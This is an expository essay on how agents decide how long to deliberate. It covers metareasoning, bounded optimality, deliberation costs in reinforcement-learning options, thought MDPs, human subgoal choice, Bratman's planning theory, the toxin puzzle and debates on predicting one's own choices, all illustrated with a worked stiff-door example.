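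This allows for agents at two levels, but only in separate models, because each decision in a model belongs to exactly one agent. An accomplice's decision to enter the lift can't be both his own and the gang's, so the model can't represent a conflict between him and the gang over that decision. Kulveit wants a theory that can describe this kind of conflict.

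## Deliberation as a costly action

So far, the agent at the stiff door has known what pushing and taking the detour are worth without having to work it out. One way to model deliberation is to treat it as another action, with its own cost and benefit.

### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea around 1990 as a theory of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning. They defined the value of a computation *c* as the improvement the agent expects it to make to its choice, minus its cost:

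$$VOC(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U_c(a)\big] - \max_a U(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here *U*(*a*) is the agent's current estimate of the value of act *a*, and *U*ᴄ(*a*) is its estimate after the computation. The agent doesn't yet know the new estimates, so it averages over their possible values.

Suppose the agent has kept a record of its earlier pushes but has never worked out how often they succeeded. It thinks each push is equally likely to have a 0.4 or a 0.5 chance of opening the door. Pushing is then worth 5.65 or 6.36, which is 6.01 on average, so without further thought the agent takes the detour, worth 6.2. If it works through the record first, it takes the detour when the answer is 0.4 and pushes when the answer is 0.5. Before the cost of thinking, this plan is worth

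$$0.5 \times 6.2 + 0.5 \times 6.36 = 6.28$$

Thinking is therefore worthwhile only if its penalty is less than about 0.08. If it took a whole step, at the usual reward of −1 and discount factor of 0.9, the plan would be worth −1 + 0.9 × 6.28 = 4.65, and the agent should leave at once. The agent could also push the door once and take the detour if it stayed shut, but that is worth 6.12, still less than going straight to the detour.

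Thinking helps only when it changes the agent's choice. If the two possible chances were 0.3 and 0.4, the agent would take the detour either way, and even a very quick look at the record would be a waste. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists this as one of two reasons not to compute. The other is that the loss from the time spent outweighs the gain.

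A computation is harder to value when it helps only in combination with others. At the door, pushing becomes the better choice once the agent is more than 77 per cent sure that the chance is 0.5. Suppose the first half of the record could make the agent at most 70 per cent sure, while the whole record would settle the matter. An agent that looks only one computation ahead gives the first half a value of zero, so it never starts. But an agent that considers every possible sequence of computations must solve a much larger problem than the original choice. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) calls optimal selection computationally intractable and proposes an algorithm that learns an approximation. The algorithm uses the fact that a computation's true value lies between its value on its own and the value of knowing everything relevant.

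*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* uses the expected value of computation to control how much effort a medical reasoning system puts into deliberation before it acts.

Thought is also difficult to fit into standard decision theory. The agent's record already implies one answer, and an agent with perfectly coherent credences would be certain of everything its information implies. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) opens with Savage's version of the problem. Someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to calculate that digit to comply with expected utility theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Lipman follows philosophers who let an agent treat logically impossible states as possible. For the agent at the door, one of the chances 0.4 and 0.5 is inconsistent with its record, and it finds out which by thinking.

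### Deciding how to decide

The agent also had to calculate that thinking was worth up to 0.08. Suppose that calculation cost 0.05 and working through the record costs another 0.05. After the calculation, the agent is right to go on, since 0.08 is more than 0.05. But the total cost is 0.10 for a gain of at most 0.08, so it would have done better not to think at all. To know this beforehand, it would have needed another calculation, which would also have had a cost.

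Economists meet this regress when they model people who choose imperfectly because thinking takes time and effort. Someone who can't find the best act may not be able to find the best way of looking for it either. In Lipman's example, a person chooses between two acts. One pays 100 dollars. The other pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and 200 dollars otherwise. The person may not know how long it would take to test the number, or whether buying a book of algorithms would help.

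Lipman builds up the person's alternatives in levels. The lowest contains the acts. The next adds *decision procedures*, which begin with either an act or a computation and specify, for each result of a computation, what to compute next or which act to take. A decision procedure is therefore a policy whose situations are the results obtained so far. The person may be unsure how well these procedures work or what they cost, so a further level adds procedures for finding that out, and so on. Lipman asks whether the levels ever stop producing anything new. That would require a set of alternatives *D* with

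$$D = \text{Proc}\big(\text{Unc}(D)\big)$$

where Unc(*D*) is everything the person is unsure of about the alternatives in *D*, and Proc gives all the procedures available for dealing with that uncertainty.

One level for each whole number is not always enough. A procedure might compute something about level 1, then level 2, and so on without end, so that it belongs to no finite level. Lipman puts such a procedure at a new level above all the finite ones and continues adding levels from there. He proves that if the sequence of levels is long enough, no procedure can draw on enough of them to fall outside the sequence, and the set stops growing. The proof assumes that the number of levels a single computation can draw on has a limit, which may be infinite, and that adding alternatives doesn't change how the person sees the existing ones. One level for each whole number is enough if there are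 finite limits on the results of each computation, the levels it draws on and the number of computations.

The economist, not the person, works through these levels to describe how the situation looks to that person, including every way they might improve their view of it. Lipman then argues that the person must choose whatever seems best to them, because nothing else could explain their choice. This answers the objection that it is inconsistent to model limited rationality as the choice of an optimal procedure.

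Lipman's result doesn't help someone decide how long to think. He proves that a suitable set exists without showing how to construct it, and he takes the agent's first impressions as given. Suppose working through the record lowers the payoff by only 0.02, so that it is worth 6.26, but the agent's first impression is that it is worth 6.1. The agent then takes the detour, and under the theory this counts as choosing the best perceived alternative. The regress ends in an impression that didn't come from further thought. Lipman describes how such impressions form as an important open problem, and he notes that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about the procedure itself.

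### Choosing a program instead of an act

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian look for a standard of rationality that a real machine can meet. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action given its information, but working out that action takes time. A chess program that searches until it finds the best move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. One could instead require the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, but finding that combination also takes time and is often harder than making the decision itself.

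They propose to judge whole programs. For a machine *M*, let *L* be the set of programs it can run, and let *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) be the average utility of running program *l* on *M* in the environments **E** that it may face. A program is *bounded optimal* if it is

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

This standard automatically accounts for the time spent thinking, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that finds brilliant moves but runs out of time is scored as having lost. At least one program always meets the standard, because a machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs.

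A bounded-optimal program may reason about its own reasoning, but only when the expected gain exceeds the utility lost by doing so. Suppose working through the record reduces utility by 0.05, and the agent meets two kinds of door equally often. At one kind, the record is worth 0.08, as before. At the other, the agent should take the detour whatever the record shows. A program that always consults the record gains 0.04 per door on average but loses 0.05, so a program that never consults it is better. Now suppose the program can tell the doors apart by glancing at their hinges, which reduces utility by 0.01. If it consults the record only at doors where the record is useful, it gains about 0.016 per door before subtracting the 0.01 for the glance, and 0.006 after. The best program therefore includes the glance. It would include a further check on whether to glance only if that check also produced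 a net gain.

Russell and Subramanian prove results of this kind for simple machines that run fixed decision rules, such as a mail sorter that has to read an address before the next letter arrives. Each rule takes a known time and gives an answer of known average quality. If each second of delay reduces the answer's value by the same amount, the best program runs the rule whose average quality is highest after subtracting the loss from delay. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the rule with the highest average quality among those that finish in time.

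When the deadline is unpredictable, a faster rule may be the better choice even if its quality is lower. In one of their examples, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds. A rule with quality 0.7 that takes 7 seconds finishes in time 30% of the time, so its expected value on its own is 0.21. A rule with quality 0.5 that takes 5 seconds finishes in time 50% of the time, so its expected value is 0.25.

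The regress ends for the machine because it just runs its program. But someone has to find that program, and *V* doesn't account for the resources used in the search. For chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't identify the best program, although by their definition one exists. So the designer now faces the question of how much to think. This is often worthwhile, because the designer can work before any deadline and the program may be used for many decisions. In the door example, if the design work used up as much as 60 units of reward, the program would make up for it after about 10,000 doors. But the designer has to know how often each kind of door occurs, and if the doors change, the program may no longer be the best one.

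### A charge for switching options

Options also save thought, because an agent that has chosen one needn't choose again until it stops. Standard models give no credit for this saving. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, add it by charging the agent an amount η, which they call a *deliberation cost*, each time an option ends and the agent has to choose the next. Running an option is otherwise free, so longer options spread the charge over more steps. For an option that continues with probability κ after each step, they calculate the average charge per step as

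$$(1 - \gamma\kappa)\,\eta$$

When γ is 0.9, the penalty is η per step for an option that always stops after one step and 0.19η for one that continues with probability 0.9.

The charge changes the test for interruption. In the interruption theorem, the agent switches whenever *V*(*s*), the value of choosing afresh, is higher than *Q*(*s*, *o*), the value of continuing. With a charge, it switches only if

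$$V(s) - Q(s, o) > \eta$$

where both values now also take account of later charges. Suppose the agent has started to push because it believed each push had a 0.5 chance of success, and then learns that the chance is 0.4. Continuing is worth 5.65 and the detour 6.2. Without a charge, the agent should switch to gain 0.55, but with a charge of 0.6 it should keep pushing. If the door jams, switching gains 16.2 and the same charge makes no difference.

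The theorem still holds if the charges count as part of the reward, so interrupting by the new test never lowers the return after charges. But the agent may collect less reward from the environment than if it could switch without charges. The new test has the same form as the margin for mistaken estimates, and Harb and colleagues mention that η can also correct for errors in the agent's value estimates.

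However, an agent that applied this test at every step would have to compare the options at every step, which is the work that the charge is supposed to represent. Harb and colleagues avoid this by training a stopping rule for each option, so the agent compares options only when the current one stops. Training determines in advance which situations justify a new comparison, much as Russell and Subramanian's designer does. The researchers also choose the size of the charge, and it doesn't measure how much computation the agent performs.

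An agent based on Option-Critic played four Atari games with and without the charge. Its options soon shrank to a single step without the charge, but with it, the agent in the maze game Amidar kept to one option along a corridor and chose again mainly at intersections.

| Charge η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
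| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

These game scores have no charges subtracted, so the improvement must come from better learning rather than saved effort. Perhaps the options stayed active long enough to become distinct skills. The results are also uneven. The agents in the table considered only the immediate charge. When an agent also considered later charges, a charge of 0.01 led to lower scores than no charge in three of the four games. An earlier flat agent scored higher than any of the option agents at Breakout and Hero, though its games started from different positions.

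### Thoughts that change only the agent

Harb and colleagues' model penalizes the agent for choosing again but doesn't represent what it thinks when it does. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) represent individual thoughts with a *thought MDP*, which adds a set of thought states and a set of thought actions to an ordinary MDP. At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action, which affects only the environment, or a thought action, which changes only its thought state and brings no reward. The agent's policy depends on both the environment state and the thought state, so a thought can change what the agent does next.

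Thinking carries no penalty except delay. If the agent thinks for *k* steps before it acts, discounting multiplies the value of everything afterwards by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. Hanna and Corrado assume that no reward is negative, because otherwise an agent facing only negative rewards could postpone them forever by thinking.

They first prove that an optimal policy never thinks. If a policy thinks for *k* steps and then takes some action, it could have taken the same action at once and avoided the delay. Thinking is useful only when the policy is still imperfect and does better in some thought states than in others.

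Hanna and Corrado show this with policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between two steps. It calculates the value of each state under the current policy, then changes the policy to pick whichever action has the highest value in each state. The second step is called *policy improvement*. For environment state *s* and thought state τ, the values it compares are

$$q(s,\tau,x) = \begin{cases} r(s,x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[v(s',\tau)] & \text{if } x \text{ is an ordinary action} \\ \gamma\, v(s,\tau') & \text{if } x \text{ is a thought leading to } \tau' \end{cases}$$

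where *v* is the value under the current policy. Suppose the policy used to take an ordinary action here and the improvement step replaces it with a thought. The thought must then have a higher value than every ordinary action, including the old one, so γ*v*(*s*, τ′) > *v*(*s*, τ). Since γ is less than 1, *v*(*s*, τ′) is higher still. The agent therefore behaves better in the new thought state than it would have in the old one, by enough to make up for the delay.

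Hanna and Corrado interpret a thought as a choice to improve the policy in the present situation before continuing to act. The thought may simply give the agent access to a better policy that it already has, without any search or prediction.

Their example is a corridor of ten squares with a reward at the right-hand end. The agent's initial policy always moves left in one thought state and always moves right in the other. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the move-left thought state first changes its thought state and then walks to the goal. In most squares, a single step to the right would be useless because the old policy would turn the agent back on the next step, whereas one thought changes all its later steps. Over further rounds, the agent learns to move right without thinking, first near the goal and then further away, until after ten rounds it never thinks.

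The same equation determines when to stop thinking. With γ at 0.9, another thought that takes a whole step is worthwhile only if it leads to a value at least 11 per cent higher than the agent could get by acting now. At the stiff door, even discovering that pushing succeeds half the time would raise the value of the best course by less than 3 per cent, so such a thought wouldn't be worthwhile.

Thinking resembles choosing an option, but a thought takes its own step, whereas an agent chooses an option and takes its first action in the same step. Hanna and Corrado suggest that their model could therefore represent the cost of switching options without a separate penalty.

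They tested the idea on a grid of 25 squares. An agent could move or produce a label, A or B, which had no effect on the grid. It first learned to imitate another agent that went to the lower right corner after A and to the upper left corner after B. It then had to visit the lower right corner followed by the upper left, with a reward only at the end. It learned this task much faster than an otherwise identical agent that couldn't produce labels, and agents without the earlier training never learned it. The successful agent produced A, went to the lower right, produced B and went to the upper left, so the labels served as two options. The agent without labels eventually learned too, apparently because a few moves towards a corner were enough to make it keep going there.

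Hanna and Corrado also asked eleven small language models to add five four-digit numbers. The models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 7.2 per cent when they had to answer directly, and from 28.5 to 96.1 per cent when the prompt included intermediate steps. Those steps gave the correct partial sums, so the models only had to add the last number. The experiment therefore shows how much correct steps would help these models, but it doesn't show how often the models would produce them.

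In a thought MDP, the same policy selects thoughts and ordinary actions, so there is no separate decision about whether to think. An agent that has learned this policy avoids a regress because it doesn't calculate the value of a thought before having it. As with bounded optimality, that work is done outside the agent's own deliberation, in this case during the training that produced the policy. The model also assumes that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, which would be false for a driver.

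### Whether people choose subgoals to save planning

If planning takes time and effort, people should break tasks down in ways that reduce the planning required. Someone who has three choices at each of eight steps faces 6,561 possible sequences. If they know a good halfway point, they can plan each half separately, with 81 sequences per half and 162 in total. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested whether people choose subgoals to make planning easier in this way.

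Their model scores a plan from state *s* to subgoal *z* by its length and the time spent finding it:

$$R(s,z) = \mathbb{E}\big[-|\pi| - t\,\big]$$

Here π is the plan, |π| is the number of states in it and *t* is the number of iterations that the search takes. A higher level picks the sequence of subgoals with the best total score. The level above that picks the set of subgoals with the best average score over all the journeys a person may have to make. For example, someone who needs to get from work to the post office might plan to go by way of a café, because they already know the way to the café.

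The best subgoals depend on how the person searches. A halfway point saves effort in breadth-first search, which checks every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. It also helps in iterative deepening, which follows one path at a time up to a set depth and starts again with a greater depth if it doesn't find the goal. But it makes a random walk less efficient, because the walk may well reach the goal without passing through the halfway point.

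Correa and colleagues compared their model with others on all 11,117 connected networks of eight places, then picked 30 of these networks at random for an experiment. Each participant learned one network by making 30 longer journeys, mixed with short ones between neighbouring places. The screen showed the places arranged randomly in a circle and only the connections from the current place, though participants could see the full map between journeys. They then answered questions about ten journeys, including which place they would visit along the way and which they would set as a subgoal. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 had learned the network well enough to be included in the analysis.

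The answers matched people's behaviour to some extent. When people took one of several equally short routes, the route agreed with the subgoal they later named in 75.3 per cent of cases, compared with the 70.5 per cent expected if they had chosen among those routes at random. People who more often declined to name a subgoal also tended to take longer routes.

Correa and colleagues compared several explanations of the answers. Solway and others proposed in 2014 that people divide a task in the way that gives the shortest description of its best solutions. Tomov and others proposed in 2020 that people look for clusters of closely connected places. A simpler rule, *betweenness centrality*, gives higher scores to places that lie on many shortest routes. The table uses a likelihood-ratio statistic to show how much better each explanation predicted the answers than random choice did, with higher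 figures being better.

| Account | "Which place would you set as a subgoal?" | "Which place would you visit along the way?" |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 |
| Shortest description | 3,930 | 3,073 |
| Clusters | 3,679 | 3,056 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 |

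Planning cost with iterative deepening did better than the accounts based on descriptions and clusters, but betweenness did better still. Correa and colleagues think people may use something like betweenness as a shortcut for finding subgoals that reduce planning. This is plausible, since the two accounts made similar predictions across the 11,117 networks. The shortcut would also avoid a form of the regress, because finding the best set of subgoals means planning every possible journey, which is far more work than planning one. But exact betweenness also depends on the shortest routes between all pairs of places, so people would need an easier way to estimate it. And if people do favour places on many shortest routes, the reason may be unrelated to planning costs.

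Correa and colleagues tested whether people just name the places they have visited most. To separate out this effect of memory, they chose the short journeys to send participants to other places more often. For the two questions in the table, visit frequency predicted participants' answers less well than every account there except planning cost with a random walk.

The evidence about planning effort is still indirect, because the experiment recorded subgoals and routes, while the estimates of effort came from the model's search methods. Subgoals may also save effort during the journey. *A space of goals* (2022) suggests that they reduce the information a traveller needs. In its example, mountaineers in poor visibility may deliberately aim to one side of their destination, then follow a feature such as a stream until they arrive. This route may be longer and no easier to plan, but it is easier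 to follow in fog.

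## What the formal models leave out of deliberation

Formal models can determine how long an agent should deliberate by counting the resources that thinking uses, but deliberation involves more than comparing known alternatives. People adopt plans with gaps in them and then resist changing those plans. They think of new things to do and sometimes of new things to want. They can decide what to do without first predicting what they will decide. They also seem to act intentionally even in small movements that a model would treat as primitive. Philosophers have based an objection to the formal models on each of these observations.

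### Plans with gaps

An option's policy specifies what to do in every state the option may reach, but few human plans are that complete. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of someone who plans to buy a book at a bookshop but has not decided which route to take or which credit card to use. A plan can also leave stretches of time open, such as the hours between a meeting and collecting a child from school. Leaving these gaps is sensible because the world may change before the details matter.

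Even a partial plan affects your other decisions before you carry it out. If you intend to be at a meeting this afternoon, you have to work out how to get there, you can ignore invitations that would make you miss it, and you can make other arrangements on the assumption that you will attend. A desire doesn't have these effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Bratman's point with someone who wants clean teeth and believes that this requires seeing a dentist, but who doesn't have to plan around a visit until they intend to go.

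Bratman and colleagues turned this account into a design for an artificial agent with limited time to think. The agent stores beliefs, desires, a library of recipes for action, and the plans it has adopted. A *means-end reasoner* proposes ways to fill the gaps in those plans, and must do so before a gap makes a plan impossible to carry out. A *compatibility filter* removes proposals that conflict with existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest.

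Policies can describe much of this. "Buy the book" could be an option whose first action is to think about the route. In a thought MDP, where thoughts count as actions, that policy is complete even though the route is still undecided. It is harder to represent how an intention affects other decisions before the agent acts on it. An option has no effect until it starts, whereas the intention to attend a meeting already rules out a long lunch beforehand. A designer could record the agent's intentions as part of the state, so that other choices depend on them. But an agent with unlimited computing power would have no reason to consult that record, since it could recompute the best course at every moment. The case for intentions therefore depends on the agent's computing power being limited.

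### When to reconsider

Plans save thought only if the agent usually sticks to them. But the agent made them with incomplete information, so it also needs some way to reconsider them. In the design by Bratman and colleagues, a *filter override* specifies the conditions under which the agent considers a proposal that conflicts with a plan.

One example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a terminal's display by replacing the picture tube, and brings a new tube. The situation Rosie finds on arrival varies.

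| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Worth the thought, as this is far cheaper |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | Not worth the thought |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | Not worth the thought |
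| A spare tube of another kind, worse than Rosie's | Keeps to the plan | Right not to think |
| A slightly better spare, and comparing them would be easy | Keeps to the plan | Should have thought |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would displace important work | Keeps to the plan | Right not to think |

No override can get all six cases right. If it could always detect when reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could make the change without deliberating. The designer has to trade unnecessary deliberation against missed improvements. Suppose reconsidering lowers utility by 1 unit, and one time in ten it reveals an alternative that raises utility by 20. An agent that always reconsiders gains 1 unit per case on average, even though its deliberation yields no improvement nine times out of ten.

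The interruption test from reinforcement learning compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing afresh. An override can't rely on that comparison, because its purpose is to avoid making it. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani requires any proposed override to take fewer resources than deliberation, so it can only be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would conclude. He notes that Bratman and colleagues didn't say what the override should contain. He suggests that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible prospect is valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. For example, Rosie knows that turning a knob is much cheaper than fitting a tube, which is enough reason to reconsider without comparing the two repairs in every other respect.

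Formal models can therefore account for the partiality and stability of plans, but only if they include limits on computation. The trained stopping rules of Harb and colleagues play a similar role to the override.

### The toxin puzzle

A harder case concerns the difference between adopting a policy and carrying it out. In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will arrive in the morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin.

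Getting the money is harder than it sounds. If you plan to take it and leave the toxin alone, you don't intend to drink the toxin, and the scanner will detect that. Intending to drink while also planning to change your mind doesn't help either, because someone with that plan at most intends to form the intention to drink.

Suppose a day's illness is as bad for you as losing 10,000 dollars. A policy of drinking is then worth 990,000 dollars, if the scanner detects that policy in you at midnight. A policy of backing out after being paid is worth nothing, because you would never be paid. So drinking is part of the best policy. By the afternoon, however, the money is either in your account or it isn't, and backing out spares you the illness in both cases.

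The interruption theorem, according to which an agent never loses by dropping a course that has become worse than a new choice, doesn't apply here, so it doesn't support backing out. Its proof assumes that, until the first interruption, an agent prepared to interrupt collects the same reward as one that isn't. The billionaire pays only people who aren't prepared to interrupt. In an MDP, reward depends on states and actions, not on what the agent would do later.

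A designer who knew about the scanner could install the drinking policy in a machine and collect the million dollars. Kavka argues that a person can't adopt that policy just by deciding to. He takes intentions to be dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The prize gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink, so you can't form the intention at will, just as you can't believe something at will without evidence. In Schwarz's terms, drinking fails Deliberational Certainty, because deciding to drink wouldn't make you certain that you will.

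The contract also rules out the obvious tricks. You may not promise someone that you will drink, arrange for your assets to go to a political party you detest if you don't, or hire a hitman to enforce the plan. Each of these would give you a reason to drink in the afternoon. You also may not hire a hypnotist or arrange to forget the relevant facts, which would bypass your deliberation.

An agent with stable intentions, which it reconsiders only when something surprises it, would drink, because nothing unexpected happens between midnight and the afternoon. It could therefore form the intention and get the money, but this doesn't show that drinking would be rational. In a paper on the stability of intentions, Bratman defends a restricted theory for reflective people and conjectures that an unrestricted "two-tier consequentialism" may suit the design of artificial planners better. On a two-tier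 view, one judges habits of reconsidering by their consequences, and then judges particular decisions by those habits. This would favour drinking for an artificial planner. But a person who can see that the money is already in the bank may reasonably ask why they should follow the habit now, even if it is a good one.

Mele observes in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that most commentators on the puzzle discuss which intentions would be rational, but that it also raises difficult questions about what intending is. I think the puzzle matters to theories of layered action even without scanners, because any agent whose partners can predict it faces a milder version.

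Policy models rank policies by their value, but a highly ranked policy is no use to an agent that cannot adopt it.

### Where alternatives and ends come from

An MDP starts with a set of actions and a reward. Bratman and colleagues criticize decision theory for similarly taking the competing alternatives as given, which assumes that somebody has already worked out the means to each end. In their design, a means-end reasoner proposes alternative ways to complete a plan, such as borrowing a book or buying it. An *opportunity analyser* proposes further alternatives when the agent notices a change, such as turning up the contrast on finding the knob at zero.

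Methods that discover options partly answer the complaint, since they add to what a higher level can choose from. But every option they find is a policy over primitive actions that the designer supplied. At the stiff door, an agent that can push and step might discover "push until the door opens" or "try twice, then take the detour". It could not discover knocking unless its primitive actions included the movements that make up a knock.

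This problem is less serious when the primitive actions are finer. People are also limited by their muscles, and every new thing they learn to do is an arrangement of movements they could already make. If a robot's primitive actions are joint torques, its possible behaviors include knocking, waving for help and many acts that nobody has thought of. Discovery then resembles human invention fairly closely. It lets the agent choose something that was possible all along, which helps an agent with limited time. The methods lack a good account of which possibilities deserve attention.

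Ends are harder to model, though some apparent changes of end are really changes of means. If you want to reach the next room because it has a comfortable chair, and then find one in the corridor, you give up the room but still want to sit down. A hierarchy can easily represent this as a higher level replacing one subgoal with another.

In other cases, people seem to find out how much they want something by thinking about it. One can model this as uncertainty about the reward. For example, an agent might think it equally likely that the next room is worth 10 to it or only 1, while staying where it is would be worth 0. If each push opens the door with probability 0.5, pushing is worth 6.36 if the room is worth 10 and −1 if it is worth 1. Pushing without reflecting therefore has an expected value of 2.68. If the agent first finds out what the room is worth to it, and stays put when the answer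 is 1, the expected value is 3.18. Reflection is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 0.5.

This treatment assumes that the room already had a definite worth for the agent to discover. If reflection instead makes a person care about something new, no single reward can score the change. Acquiring a new end usually looks like a mistake by the old reward, because the person will then do less to serve the old ends, but it looks like an improvement by the new one. The design by Bratman and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because the agent can adopt and abandon intended ends but its desires come from outside deliberation. Similarly, in Cariani's example, a theatre-goer reconsiders a trip after ceasing to enjoy musicals, so the change of desire prompts the deliberation rather than resulting from it. Option discovery doesn't solve the problem either, since even methods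 that invent subgoals evaluate them by a standard that the designer chose.

### Predicting one's own choice

To value an option, a higher level has to predict what the lower level will do. If both levels belong to one agent, the agent is predicting its own acts, and some philosophers deny that an agent can do this while deliberating.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Isaac Levi argues that you can be certain you will take one of your alternatives, but should not assign a probability to any particular one. His main argument uses bets, a standard way of measuring credence. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7.

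The agent at the door values the detour at 6.2 and pushing at 5.65. Suppose it is offered a bet that costs 0.9 and pays 1 if it takes the detour. Buying the bet and taking the detour brings 6.3, compared with 6.2 for the detour alone. The same reasoning applies at any price below 1, so the agent's betting rate for the detour is 1. If that rate measured its credence, the agent would be certain of taking the detour before it had decided. Levi holds that an act you are certain not to perform is no longer available to you. Only the best alternative would then remain, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

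Levi argues that if probabilities for one's own acts can't be used to calculate expected values, they are useless to someone deliberating. He doesn't claim that they are contradictory. Wolfgang Spohn had argued similarly in 1977 that a decision depends on how much you like each act, not on how probable the act is.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the inference from bets to credences. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying. A bet on your own act interferes with the act in the same way, so it doesn't measure what you believed beforehand. Hájek also questions the claim about certainty. You may be sure that you will choose the best alternative without yet knowing which it is, and you deliberate to find out.

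Hájek adds that people often have good evidence about what they will choose, such as their past choices or a slight inclination that only they can feel. Forbidding credences about one's own choices would also affect beliefs about other things. Suppose Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. If he can't assign a credence to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either.

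Some theories of choice seem to need these probabilities too. Jeffrey's formula uses the credence in an outcome given an act, and the usual definition of a conditional credence divides by the credence in the act. Hájek prefers to treat conditional credences as basic, which would remove this need.

In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova replies that Hájek is right about some of the arguments but overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. She sees the puzzle as how someone deciding what to do should take account of evidence about what they are likely to do.

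James Joyce argues that deliberating agents do have beliefs about what they will decide, but needn't match them to their record of past choices, because these beliefs are self-fulfilling. If becoming confident that you will take the detour leads you to take it, your confidence supplies its own evidence. Joyce also insists that an agent must not use the probability of an act to calculate that act's value, since "I will probably do this, so I should" is a bad argument.

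In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) conclude that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. Levi's side says that a deliberating agent forms an intention and then acquires a belief about what it will do. Joyce counts the intention, as it forms, as a special kind of belief. Both accept that the agent, unlike an observer, doesn't have to weigh evidence to settle what it will do. This seems right about Joyce but less so about Hájek, who gives ordinary evidence a larger role.

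Both sides of the dispute limit the special status to acts the agent is now deliberating about, which is the most useful point for policy hierarchies. Joyce excludes acts that will result from future deliberation, and Frank Ramsey accepted in 1929 that people can treat their own future conduct as something to predict, asking whether they will be able to keep it up. A higher level that takes the lower-level policy as given can therefore predict that policy without contradicting Levi.

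The difficulty returns when the agent could treat the same conduct either way. Suppose each push opens the door half the time, but the agent knows that after one failed push it tends to stand idle for a step and then take the detour. If it predicts that it will do so again, pushing is worth

$$-1 + 0.9\,\big(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4.58\big) \approx 5.56$$

where 4.58 is the value of the detour after an idle step. The agent should then take the detour at once. If it regards persistence as part of what it is now deciding, pushing is worth 6.36 and it should push. The right answer depends on whether a decision made now would really control what happens after a failed push. The options framework assumes that it would, because a chosen option runs as specified unless a rule interrupts it.

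A higher level may also be unable to predict a lower level that learns of the prediction. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, suggests that we can't always predict what a free agent will do, even if we have full information and the agent uses no randomness. For example, a contrary porter might fetch the key if he hears that he will use his shoulder, and use his shoulder if he hears that he will fetch the key. Any definite prediction he hears will be false, but his employer can still predict what he will do by keeping the prediction from him.

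### Deliberation as changing probabilities

Brian Skyrms modeled deliberation as a process in which an agent revises the probabilities it assigns to its own acts. As Hájek describes it, the agent starts undecided, with some credence in each alternative. It calculates the expected utility of each, raises its credence in those that do better than its present mixture, and repeats the process. The agent has decided when its credence in one alternative is nearly 1.

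One of Skyrms's rules for the revision is

$$p'(A) = \frac{k\,p(A) + g(A)}{k + \sum_B g(B)}$$

Here *p*(*A*) is the present probability of act *A*, and *g*(*A*) is the amount by which *A*'s expected utility exceeds the average for all the acts, weighted by their present probabilities. If *A* is no better than that average, *g*(*A*) is zero. The number *k* sets how cautiously the agent moves.

If the values of the acts are fixed, the process is only a slow way to reach the best one. It is more interesting when the values depend on what the agent expects to do. Suppose a guard who is good at predicting people stands at one of two doors. The left door leads to something worth 10 and the right door to something worth 5, but the agent gets nothing if it chooses the guarded door. If the agent thinks it will go left with probability *p*, it also expects the guard to be on the left with probability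 *p*. The expected value of going left is then 10(1 − *p*), and the expected value of going right is 5*p*.

At *p* = 0.5, left is worth 5 and right 2.5, so the agent leans towards the left. With *k* = 10, its probability of going left rises to 0.556, then to 0.586, and approaches 2/3, where both doors are worth 10/3 and the agent has no reason to adjust further. An agent that simply chose the better door at the start would have gone left on the assumption that the guard was equally likely to be at either door, but choosing left would have made that assumption false.

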